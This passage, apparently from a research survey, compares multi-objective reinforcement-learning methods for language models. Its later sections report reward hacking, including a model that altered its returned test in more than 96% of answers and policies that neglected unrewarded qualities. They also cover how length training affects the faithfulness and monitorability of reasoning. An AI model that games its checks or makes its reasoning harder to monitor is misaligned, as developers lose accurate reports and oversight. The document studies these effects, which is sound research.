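The next table compares the share of answers that passed every check, on the MBPP programming problems and on IFM5, whose prompts have up to five checkable instructions. The figures are means and standard deviations over three training seeds.

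| Method | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | IFM5, Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.0% | 62.4% | 27.1% |
| GRPO, all-pass | 41.5 ± 1.0% | 66.5 ± 0.3% | 56.4 ± 0.8% |
| GRPO, pass-rate | 42.5 ± 0.6% | 66.6 ± 0.5% | 57.1 ± 1.7% |
| DPO on dominance pairs | 39.7 ± 2.3% | 66.3 ± 0.8% | 61.0 ± 0.6% |
| GraphDPO | 41.3 ± 1.4% | 65.9 ± 1.0% | 59.6 ± 2.2% |
| POLPO's loss, ranking by pass rate | 42.0 ± 1.9% | 67.4 ± 2.1% | not tested |
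| POLPO | 44.7 ± 0.6% | 67.9 ± 0.8% | 61.3 ± 0.2% |

POLPO had the highest average in every column, but its lead is clear only for the smaller model on MBPP. On IFM5, DPO on dominance pairs achieved more than 90% of POLPO's gain over GRPO with the pass-rate reward, and the remaining 0.3-point gap between DPO and POLPO could be due to chance. Prompts with five instructions remained hard for every method. POLPO satisfied all five 26% of the time, compared with 21% for GRPO with the pass-rate reward.

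*Beyond Pairs* (2026) introduces GraphDPO. For each answer that dominates others, GraphDPO raises the probability of choosing that answer over all the ones it dominates, then adds up the results. *Beyond Pairs* found that GraphDPO beat pairwise and listwise methods on reasoning and programming, but cautions that the way it used reference solutions may have exaggerated their benefit. In tests by Yamashita and colleagues without reference solutions, GraphDPO scored better than ordinary DPO on dominance pairs in one column and worse in two.

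It is unclear how much of POLPO's success on MBPP comes from not comparing programs that pass different tests. With only three tests per problem, such programs rarely appeared in the same group. At most about 7% of the smaller model's groups and 2% of the larger model's had an order that was only partial, and about another 1% had programs with different results but none that dominated another. In all the other groups, ranking by dominance and ranking by pass rate give the same order. The 2.7-point difference between the last two rows on the smaller model must therefore come from a small share of groups, or partly from chance.

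Another control raises doubts about the ranking loss itself. Yamashita and colleagues used the coefficients that POLPO gives each answer when all scores are equal as advantages in GRPO. This version scored 40.5% and 66.2% on MBPP, below ordinary GRPO. They conclude that POLPO needs both the dominance relation and its likelihood.

However, they set β to 0.001. At that value, the log-probabilities of two answers have to move apart by 1,000 before the probability of a comparison rises from 50% to 73%, so POLPO's coefficients probably stayed close to their starting values as well. With one update per batch, clipping had no effect either. Two main differences remain: POLPO sums over an answer's tokens while GRPO averages over them, and POLPO's learning rate was 2.5 to 5 times as high. Running the control at several learning rates would show whether the likelihood matters.

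The remaining coding results come from single training runs. On the introductory problems of APPS, a set of competition-style tasks, POLPO solved 25.9%, compared with 24.3% for the next-best method. After training on a third dataset, it scored 72.6% on an extended version of HumanEval, three problems more than GRPO, which scored 70.7%.

MathIF is the closest of these tests to training on correctness and format together. It adds one to three instructions to each of 420 maths problems, and joint success requires the model to give the right answer and follow every instruction. With Qwen3-0.6B's thinking mode off, POLPO reached 21.4% joint success and GRPO with the all-pass reward reached 20.2%, a difference of five problems. With thinking on, POLPO reached 33.8%, DPO on dominance pairs 31.9% and GRPO with the pass-rate reward 30.7%. There is no measure of variation between seeds for these figures.

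POLPO's maths accuracy without thinking was 26.9%, compared with 31.4% for the all-pass reward. Dominance treats correctness as one check among several, so a developer who cares more about correctness can't give it more weight.

### When no answer dominates another

If no answer in a group dominates another, every ranking is consistent with the Pareto comparisons, so the rankings' total probability is 1 and the loss is zero. For example, a group might consist of correct answers that are too long and wrong answers that are short enough. This group gives POLPO no training signal, whereas a weighted sum that favours correctness would reinforce the correct answers.

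Such groups were rare in these experiments, at most 1.3% of groups in any dataset. Groups gave no signal much more often because their answers all had identical results. On IFM5, this was true of 52% of groups before training and 85% afterwards, in many cases because every answer passed every check. Before training, POLPO got a signal from 48% of the groups, the same share as the pass-rate reward, while the all-pass reward got one from 18%.

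Dominance could become rarer as the number of checks grows. If answers pass each of five independent checks half the time, one of two random answers dominates the other 41% of the time. With 20 checks, this falls to 0.6%, and a group of 16 answers contains fewer than one such pair on average. Real checks are often positively correlated, which makes dominance more common than in these examples.

### Ranking every answer in layers

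Turning dominance into ranks lets training compare more of the answers in a group, but dominance doesn't support all of those comparisons. The answers that no other answer dominates get rank 1. The algorithm then sets them aside, gives rank 2 to the undominated answers among the rest, and so on. In the earlier example, programs 1 and 2 get rank 1 and program 3 gets rank 2, so program 2 ranks above program 3 even though neither dominates the other.

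Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, used these ranks to train models that call tools. Their method, ParetoPO, has one reward for a correct answer and another for using few tool calls. The second reward is highest when the number of calls equals the fewest that any successful rollout has needed for that question. An answer of rank ρ gets the advantage

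$$A=N-\rho+1+\beta(\hat r-0.5)$$

where N is the number of ranks and r̂ is the answer's weighted reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its rank. Since β is at most 1, the weights cannot lift an answer above one with a better rank. They matter when a correct answer with three calls and a wrong answer with one call share a rank, which can happen because neither dominates the other. In a group with no dominance at all, every answer has rank 1, and only the weighted reward separates them.

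Taken literally, the formula gives every answer a positive advantage. If all the answers in a group fail in the same way, each gets +1, so training would reinforce the failure unless the program also subtracts the group's mean.

| Method | MATH500, 1.5B model | Tool calls | Natural Questions, 3B model | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy only | 77.8% | 2.1 | 40.4% | 1.4 |
| OTC-GRPO, rewards fewer calls | 74.0% | 1.3 | 44.4% | 1.0 |
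| MO-GRPO | 71.2% | 2.0 | 41.2% | 1.8 |
| ParetoPO | 80.0% | 0.9 | 48.0% | 0.9 |

ParetoPO dominates the other three methods on both tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that unnecessary calls add noise and lengthen the rollout, so cutting them can also improve accuracy. When they replaced the ranks with ordinary GRPO advantages, accuracy fell by 3.0 points on MATH500 and 1.1 on Natural Questions.

Before the ranking stage, ParetoPO trains on a weighted sum multiplied by a smoothed version of the hypervolume factor described earlier. GRPO's division by the standard deviation should cancel that factor. The results are consistent with this, since fixed weights lowered accuracy by only 0.9 and 0.7 points.

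Pareto ranks reduced the role of the weights, but the weights still had to be chosen with some care. On MATH500, raising accuracy's share of the weight from 20% to 60% increased accuracy from 71.5% to 80.0% and calls from 0.6 to 0.9. At 80%, accuracy fell to 78.7% and the model made more calls.

### Separate models, mixed models and weights in the prompt

Testing several weights, as Li and colleagues did, is also the simplest way to produce a range of trade-offs. The developer fully optimises a separate model for each setting and keeps them all, but the number of models grows quickly with the number of rewards. Steps of 0.1 give 11 combinations for two rewards and 66 for three.

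*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed training only one model per reward and averaging their parameters:

$$\theta(w)=w\,\theta_1+(1-w)\,\theta_2$$

With w = 0.7, every parameter of the new model is 70% of its value in the first model plus 30% of its value in the second. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, as these two are, often still work when averaged this way, though an average of two unrelated networks would normally be useless. *Rewarded soups* found that averaging fine-tuned models worked for chat models, image captioning, image generation and simulated walking, none of which has a single right answer that a program can check.

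Correctness and length pose a problem for this method because a model trained only on brevity can earn the full reward with an empty answer. Averaging that model with an accurate one may not produce a model that is both accurate and brief. A later variant, Bone Soups, trains each model on a mixture of rewards, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, so no model would be trained on brevity alone. DLER successfully mixed parameters after training on verifiable rewards, but it combined a trained model with its own starting point, not two models trained on different rewards.

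The third option is a single policy that takes the weights as input. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) put the weights at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and used the same weights to compute the reward. Their method, MAESTRO, samples new weights for each prompt, increasingly favouring those for which the policy currently does badly.

For a seven-billion-parameter model with one reward for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, eleven separate training runs took 101.9 GPU-hours, rewarded soups took 18.5, and MAESTRO took 9.0, about as much as one of the separate runs. MAESTRO also had the highest average hypervolume over five seeds on all three pairs of objectives, though on humour and helpfulness its Pareto front was about level with Bone Soups'.

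The way the weights are drawn affects the resulting front. When the distribution was fixed, concentrating it on balanced weights gave the best of three fronts for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. On a summarisation task, many of MAESTRO's settings dominated others because the two rewards hardly conflicted.

All these rewards came from learned models, so the figures are a better guide to how much compute the methods need than to how they would perform with verifiers. L1, the method that adds "Think for 1,000 tokens" to a maths problem, shows that a policy can learn to follow a number in the prompt when the rewards are verifiable. L1's number is a target length, which is easier to interpret than a weight because the policy can tell from the prompt alone what it has to do.

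Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Vector Policy Optimization*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to find routes through mazes, with rewards for reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava, and included the reward weights in its input. The trained policy ignored the weights, scoring 0.205 whether it received the intended ones or random ones, and six attempts were no better than three. The two studies used different algorithms, tasks and ways of drawing weights, so it is unclear why only one policy learned to respond to them. A developer can quickly check for this problem by changing the weights in a few prompts and seeing whether the answers change.

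### Several answers from one policy

In Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, the user never states a preference. Instead, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, one after another in a single rollout, and a later search step picks from them.

In their experiments each rollout contained three answers. The program draws random weights, finds the best of the three for each draw and averages the winning scores:

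$$R(S)=\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{y\in S}\ w\cdot r(x,y)\Big]$$

Suppose one answer has rewards of (0.9, 0.1) and another has (0.1, 0.9). A set with two copies of the first answer scores 0.5 on average across the weights, while a set with one of each scores 0.7, because the set is scored by whichever answer is better under each weighting. If a single answer satisfies every requirement, it is the best answer for all weights, so the set needs no others.

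VPO misses the same answers as a weighted sum. An answer with rewards of (0.5, 0.45), like policy B in the section on weighted sums, never scores highest against those two under any weights, so including it adds no reward. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that a large enough best set contains every answer that scores highest for some range of weights, and that no other answers are needed.

They sampled 30 answers to each prompt and measured the highest weighted reward among all 30 and among three of them chosen at random. Both measurements used the fixed weights from GRPO's training. Max@k trains for the best of several answers, using the same weights.

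| Task | Untrained, 3 / 30 | GRPO, 3 / 30 | Max@k, 3 / 30 | VPO, 3 / 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several documents | 0.310 / 0.423 | 0.711 / 0.728 | 0.757 / 0.802 | 0.742 / 0.832 |
| Mazes | 0.341 / 0.714 | 0.432 / 0.432 | 0.526 / 0.577 | 0.512 / 0.593 |
| Chains of five linked entities | 0.081 / 0.153 | 0.212 / 0.236 | 0.206 / 0.237 | 0.213 / 0.279 |
| Tool calls | 0.112 / 0.123 | 0.921 / 0.925 | 0.940 / 0.954 | 0.897 / 0.952 |

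Models trained with GRPO gain almost nothing from extra attempts because their answers have become nearly identical, while models trained with VPO keep improving. But training with Max@k gives much of the same benefit on three of the four tasks without random weights. On the mazes, the untrained model with 30 attempts beats every trained model, so training there improved single answers but reduced what a long search could find.

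VPO also receives rewards for three answers per rollout. To allow for this, the team gave GRPO three times as many rollouts on the document questions. The best of three GRPO answers then scored 0.763, compared with 0.779 for VPO. This difference of 0.016 is weak evidence that VPO is better, because ordinary GRPO scored 0.741 in this set of runs and 0.711 in the table above.

VPO is a poor choice for a system that returns a single answer. On competitive programming problems, GRPO was better with one attempt, and VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. When the rewards were five learned quality scores that nearly always agreed, VPO did no better than ordinary training because there were hardly any trade-offs to cover.

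### Rewarding new points on the front

In October 2026, Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, rewarded the size of an answer's contribution to the front directly. Their models write code that describes digital circuits, for which designers want low power, short delays and a small area. The prompt lists the circuits found so far with their measurements, and the policy has to add another. The reward is

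$$R=\begin{cases}1+\Delta HV & \text{if the circuit passes its tests}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the new circuit adds to the earlier ones, capped at 3.

In an example with only power and area, the reference circuit scores 1 on each. A list containing one circuit as good as the reference covers an area of 1. A new circuit that scores 1.5 on power and 0.8 on area adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the covered area, so its reward is 1.4. A copy of the first circuit adds nothing, so its reward is 1.

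Unlike VPO's reward, hypervolume also increases when a point is added in a dent in the Pareto front. Measured from (0, 0), the answers at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) together cover an area of 0.17, and adding the one at (0.5, 0.45) raises this to 0.31.

After each round of training, the program added the best new circuits to the lists in the prompts, so the policy trained on longer and longer histories. Takeshita and colleagues then had each model write ten circuits in a row for 45 test problems. The table gives the hypervolume as a share of the hypervolume that the best circuits from all methods cover together.

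| Training | 3B model, first circuit | 3B model, ten circuits | 7B model, first circuit | 7B model, ten circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 13.1% | 19.1% | 23.1% | 38.4% |
| One combined score | 10.4% | 18.0% | 23.5% | 37.8% |
| One combined score, with lists of earlier circuits | 17.2% | 21.6% | 27.7% | 32.0% |
| Hypervolume reward, with lists | 22.9% | 32.4% | 26.7% | 43.2% |

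The third row is the most useful comparison because it differs from the last row only in the reward. With a single combined score as the reward, a policy could do well by copying a good circuit from its prompt, and it often wrote only one distinct circuit in ten attempts. The hypervolume reward removed most of the incentive to copy. On the smaller model, part of its lead was already there with the first circuit, so variety doesn't explain all of it.

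Training used just 78 problems, which is encouraging for developers with little data. But the team chose those problems because area and delay conflicted in them, and it tested on only one benchmark. The gain over the untrained 7B model was a modest 4.8 points.

### Cost, control and coverage

| Approach | Training | How the user gets a trade-off | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 11 weights | 101.9 GPU-hours | Picks one of 11 models | Only the trained settings |
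| Rewarded soups | 18.5 GPU-hours | Averages two models in any proportion | A continuous range, with no training in between |
| Weights in the prompt | 9.0 GPU-hours | Writes the weights | A continuous range, if the policy responds to them |
| VPO | One run, several answers per rollout | Chooses among finished answers | Answers that are best for some weights |
| Hypervolume reward | Several rounds | Chooses among finished answers | Can include dents in the front |

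The GPU-hour figures come from the comparison by Lee and colleagues, so they apply to one task and two rewards. With three rewards, a grid of weights in steps of 0.1 would take over 600 GPU-hours if each run used the same number as before, while rewarded soups would need only one more run than with two rewards.

For two or three known trade-offs, separate training runs are still reasonable. They are easy to check, and a failure in one does not affect the others. A policy that takes objective weights in its prompt makes more sense when users want different trade-offs from the same service, if someone has tested whether the policy follows those weights.

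VPO and the hypervolume reward shift part of the computation to the time of use, since the model has to write several answers for every request. There also has to be a way to choose among them. Circuit designers can simulate each candidate, and programmers may have tests to run. But a maths checker that needs the known solution can't check answers to a new problem. A developer who relied on one in training could still measure the candidates' length and format, but wouldn't know which of them was correct.

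## What happens to qualities that no reward measures?

Weighted sums, constraints and Pareto ranks use only the rewards a developer has defined. People also want answers to be clear, honest and safe, and checks on tags or length measure none of these. Training can therefore raise every reward and still make the answers worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a simple model of the problem. People value several attributes of the world, all of which draw on a limited resource, but the reward covers only some of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower a missing attribute slightly to increase a rewarded one, so the state would not be final.

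Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder result. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort between qualities and gives quality i the weight

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if a check covers it}\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

Here w is how much the developer values the quality, r is its weight in the reward, and λ is how much the reward, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. A quality that no reward measures provably never gets more effort than the developer would want, and usually gets less.

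For example, suppose there are four equally valuable qualities, every w and r is 1, λ is 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it.

| Qualities checked | Effort on each checked quality | Effort on each unchecked quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 14% | 1.89 |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 1.90 |
| 3 | 31% | 8% | 1.94 |
| 4 | 25% | none left | 2.00 |

Each new reward improves the total score but shifts optimization away from qualities that are still unmeasured. For example, if no reward measures clarity, it may get worse when a developer adds a format reward and again when they add a length reward.

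Both proofs assume that the qualities compete. A length limit does make them compete, because tokens used for explanation can't be used for calculation. But some qualities improve together, and real training stops well short of an optimum, so measuring the size of the harm requires experiments. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which even a reward that includes everything people value can lead to catastrophe.

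### Passing a check without doing the task

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) report the clearest measured case of gaming in *Right in the Right Way*. They gave a three-billion-parameter model arithmetic puzzles along with a test program. The model was supposed to return its solution and the unchanged test, but the reward came from running whatever test it returned, and GRPO taught it to alter the test. By the end of training, more than 96% of its answers passed the returned test but would have failed the original.

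Combining rule-based rewards does not protect a quality that none of them measures. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that had to reason about two research ideas and pick the better one. It was rewarded for the right choice and the right format. Late in training, its answers grew very long and the rewards dropped. The answers then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the tags and the choice, and the rewards recovered.

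An extra reward sometimes closes a loophole, but each additional shaping reward also gives the policy something new to exploit, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). *TRACE* (2026) first rewarded well-structured arguments, and the policy produced a single claim with hardly any evidence. Adding a length reward led to well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant. Only a third reward, for correct answers, made the reasoning relevant to the problem. These observations were preliminary and came without figures, but it makes sense that the reward closest to the real aim helped most.

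### Passing the check and neglecting the rest

A policy can also pass a check without exploiting a flaw in it while the rest of the answer gets worse. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained Tülu 3, an open eight-billion-parameter model, on requests with added constraints, such as a minimum number of words. The reward measured only whether answers met the constraints. They evaluated the model on IFEval, IFBench and AlpacaEval 2, the last of which uses a language model to judge answers to ordinary requests.

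| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Constraints only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Constraints and a reward model | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

In one extreme case, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords and at least 972 words. The model repeated the keywords over and over.

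Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the answers without showing it the constraints, and it rated those from before training higher. This is weaker evidence than the 12-point fall on AlpacaEval, because a judge that isn't shown an odd constraint may give a lower score to even the best answer that obeys it. AlpacaEval's prompts have no such constraints.

The remedy applied only to answers that earned some constraint reward, adding 1 if a reward model scored the answer above 7 and subtracting 0.5 if not. This recovered 84% of the loss on AlpacaEval but kept less than a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The run also used half as many rollouts per prompt, so the reward model may not explain the whole difference. The remedy also needs a reward model that works, which many developers lack.

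Code also has qualities that a reward can fail to measure. Damani and colleagues asked a model to fix bugs in short programs without rewriting them from scratch. Because it was rewarded only for passing the tests, the model learned to rewrite the programs anyway. The new code worked, but a programmer would have had to read all of it again.

### Gaining one skill and losing another

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that tests whether reasoning models follow instructions such as "use no commas" while solving maths problems. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on only 50.7% of the problems. POLPO was later tested on the same benchmark.

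They then trained several models on maths. Some only imitated long worked solutions, some did this and then had reinforcement learning, and some had only reinforcement learning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Followed every instruction | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
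| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| The same, with a format reward of 0.1 | 14.5% | 24.8% |

On one model, instruction following fell as maths improved, but most of the drop came from imitation training. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards raised maths accuracy by almost ten points, and the model failed only one more instruction-following problem out of 420. On the three other models, no kind of training lowered instruction following by more than nine problems, so there is little evidence of a general decline.

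Longer reasoning seemed to make instruction following worse. Fu and colleagues continued training DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, which followed every instruction 17.1% of the time, with different limits on length. The figure rose to 19.0% with a limit of 1,000 tokens and fell to 14.3% with 8,000, while maths accuracy moved in the opposite direction. But with a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model gained 3.9 points in maths and followed every instruction on only one fewer problem, so better maths does not always require much worse instruction following. Part of the cause may be that longer reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's instruction following rose from 43.8% to 59.3% without any training, although its correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

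The results of Pyatkin and Fu are consistent with each other. Training improved the skill it rewarded, whether constraint following or maths, while qualities the reward left out tended to drift.

Safety can change too, and not always in the same direction. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models trained to reason briefly. On Qwen3-8B, L1-Exact lowered the share of harmful requests handled safely from 68.8% to 58.8% but raised accuracy on a test in 29 languages from 65.9% to 68.2%. On DeepScaleR-1.5B, it hardly affected safety but lowered the share of unanswerable questions recognised from 51.0% to 34.6%. Telling Qwen3-8B to be concise lowered safety by 5.8 points, so short reasoning itself, rather than changes to the model, may cause some of the loss.

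### Can people still use the reasoning?

People and automated monitors read a model's written reasoning to understand its answers and to catch unwanted behaviour. A correctness reward does not require the reasoning to be readable, or even to exist. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a reward for the right label cut explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no content. Instructions are not a dependable substitute for a reward. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that even the best open model it tested followed instructions about the language, format or length of its reasoning less than 25% of the time. (The next section covers reasoning that slips out of the user's language.)

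In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured readability by giving weaker models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and checking whether they could finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of 12 reasoning models and the least repetitive, yet it ranked 11th on this measure. Overall, accuracy had a weak negative correlation with the measure (−0.39), though Kimi K2 ranked first on it and was among the four most accurate models. The models differ in much more than their rewards, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning made reasoning harder to follow.

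The best controlled evidence comes from Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three models on 2,223 competition maths problems with truncation, L1-Exact or Kimi k1.5's group-relative length reward, then tested them on other subjects. To measure faithfulness, they asked other models to predict the trained model's answer to a new question from its answer to a similar one, with and without its reasoning. The score is

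$$\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

where a is the share of correct predictions. If the reasoning raises this share from 60% to 72%, the score is 0.12/0.40, or 30%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. With L1, Olmo3-7B's reasoning became about 70% shorter and its faithfulness score dropped from 38% to about 21%. But truncation shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% without reducing its score. The Kimi reward shortened that model's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

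The main cause was that the trained models had become less consistent, rather than that steps were missing. No explanation can predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After training with L1, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range and in about a quarter of samples for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers followed glucose less closely.

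Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning alone that something had swayed the model's answer. Shortening the reasoning mostly had little effect. When the influence was a user's views, the monitor's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, never fell by more than 0.08, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. On medical questions with a misleading hint, most losses were 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a 512-token target, which lost more than 0.2 on all three models. The drop depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length, so a developer should compare the trained model with the model before training.

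Earlier work was just as mixed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitoring, while Max Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted harm from length penalties and found it in toy tasks.

### The KL penalty and held-out checks

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. In the arithmetic experiment, Damani and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and cheating stayed above 96% each time. The penalty compares the probabilities of individual tokens, and a dishonest answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. They did not try the 0.04 used for DeepSeekMath, so a stronger penalty might have helped. But in their story-writing experiment, raising β already limited the gain in reward.

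Tests that are kept out of training can at least reveal a problem. In instruction following, many models that scored above 80% on IFEval scored below 50% on IFBench, which uses 58 new types of constraint. But to detect neglect, a held-out test has to measure a different quality from the one being rewarded. In the Tülu experiment, the IFBench score rose by 19 points while the AlpacaEval score fell by 12, so a developer who looked only at IFBench would have missed the decline.

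If a held-out check finds a problem, the developer can change the reward and train again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, updating the reward over time can lead to better outcomes than keeping it fixed from the start. But a check that becomes part of the reward is no longer held out, so the developer needs a new one.

### VARL and its learned judge

Damani and colleagues propose learning the missing qualities from examples. Their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), trains a second network, called a discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the policy's own answers. The reward is gated by correctness:

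$$R=y\,D$$

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration.

An ideal discriminator gives an answer the score D = ρ/(ρ + π), where ρ is how often that kind of answer occurs in the demonstrations and π is how often the policy produces it. In the story-writing experiment, 10% of human stories had an ominous tone, but more than half of the stories written after ordinary GRPO did. If the policy's share were exactly half and tone were the only difference, an ominous story would score 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 and any other story 0.9/1.4 = 0.64. The reward therefore pushes the policy back towards the human mix. Because the program keeps retraining the discriminator, the reward can also adjust to tendencies that appear later.

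VARL raised accuracy on bug fixing from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human ones. In story writing, a model judge preferred its stories to human ones 22% of the time, up from 2%. Ordinary GRPO scored slightly higher but produced much less varied stories. On the arithmetic puzzles, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and only 1% of answers involved cheating, though 10% of the demonstrations did. Cheating briefly increased around step 30, then died out, probably because the discriminator had learned to detect it.

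However, VARL brings back a learned judge, which has its own weaknesses. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's answers swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues solved this by having Gemini summarise each story's plot, style and tone first, but this adds another model that must work well in the language concerned. They reduced the instability of training but did not eliminate it. Each experiment had 15,000 to 25,000 training examples, and the arithmetic demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, not from people. Nobody knows yet how well VARL works with a few hundred examples, which may be all that a developer in a small language has. Even with plenty of examples, VARL rewards answers for resembling the demonstrations, so it could penalise an answer that is better than them in an unusual way.

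### How much of the gain is real?

These drawbacks look worse if the gains are smaller than reported. Tu and colleagues argue that many gains from verifiable rewards are partly artefacts of measurement.

One cause is unequal numbers of attempts. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. Comparing a trained model's best of eight with an untrained model's single attempt would therefore show a large gain even if training had no effect.

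Tu and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions. Open-RS3's score on AIME 2024 dropped from 46.7% to 30.9%, and DeepScaleR's from 43.1% to 38.5%. But six of the 14 scores they compared went up, and the average fell by only 2.2 points. These results are good evidence that scores depend on test conditions. They are weak evidence about how much of any gain would disappear, because the comparison covers only trained models.

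Another cause is guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of success is worth making. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 only 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), and its confidence better predicted whether it was right, so that gain was at least partly real. Training Qwen2.5-32B to imitate R1's reasoning cut unanswered questions from 2,492 to 76, while accuracy on the questions attempted both before and after stayed at about 17%. A comparable model trained with reinforcement learning left 63 unanswered. Imitation can therefore remove a model's caution as thoroughly as reinforcement learning does.

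The last cause is memorisation. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each maths problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached the right final answer on 58% of MATH-500, an older benchmark, but on none of AIME 2025. A small Llama model scored 2.8% and 0%. The Qwen model had probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems. Comparing two reward schemes on the same Qwen model is still reasonable, because both runs start with the same memorised problems. But to show that either scheme improved the model's reasoning, a developer needs problems written after the model's training data were collected.

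## What do experiments in low-resource languages and small models show?

Most of the experiments described so far trained models in English. In another language, the policy may find correct answers more easily by reasoning in English, so a developer who wants readable reasoning must also keep it in the target language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tested this in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* with models that had learned to reason in Greek. Despite the title, they describe Greek as mid-resource because it is an official EU language with open models of its own, so their results are only a rough guide to languages with much less data.

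### Teaching models to reason in Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos started from four open models by Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Each has between 21 and 36 billion parameters but uses only about four billion per token. The original models reasoned about Greek questions in English or in a mixture of Greek and Latin scripts. The researchers fine-tuned them on worked solutions to Greek problems paired with their English originals. The models then reasoned in Greek on 97–98% of Greek questions and in English on English ones.

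The fine-tuned Qwen3.6 model still had three faults. About 24% of its responses lacked the requested answer line, and 3.5% leaked the answer into the reasoning section. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, it obeyed only 45% of the time. A program can check for each of these faults, so the researchers trained the model further with GRPO and five rewards:

- **Correctness:** the final number matches the known answer, and the response is complete.
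- **Language:** the reasoning is in the language of the question, or in the one the prompt asks for.
- **Format:** the response contains the requested answer line.
- **Termination:** the response ends within the token limit.
- **Obedience:** if the prompt names a reasoning language, the reasoning uses it.

The paper does not give the weights of these rewards, so it is hard to judge how much each one counted.

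Even the correctness check made errors. In Greek, 17,500 is written as 17.500, and the team's earlier scorer read such numbers as decimals. Six of the Qwen model's answers used this notation, and the scorer wrongly rejected five of them. This hardly changed the test score, but the same mistake in a reward would have taught the model to avoid normal Greek notation.

Token limits also need adjusting, because Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in these models. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 90% of responses were cut off and received no correctness reward, so the researchers raised the limit to 1,536.

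Testing 28 ways of cheating the reward before training exposed three flaws in the draft, including one that gave full marks to fluent Greek with no calculation in it. The final version gives credit for good behaviour only if the reasoning contains an intermediate value other than the answer.

### What the rewards fixed

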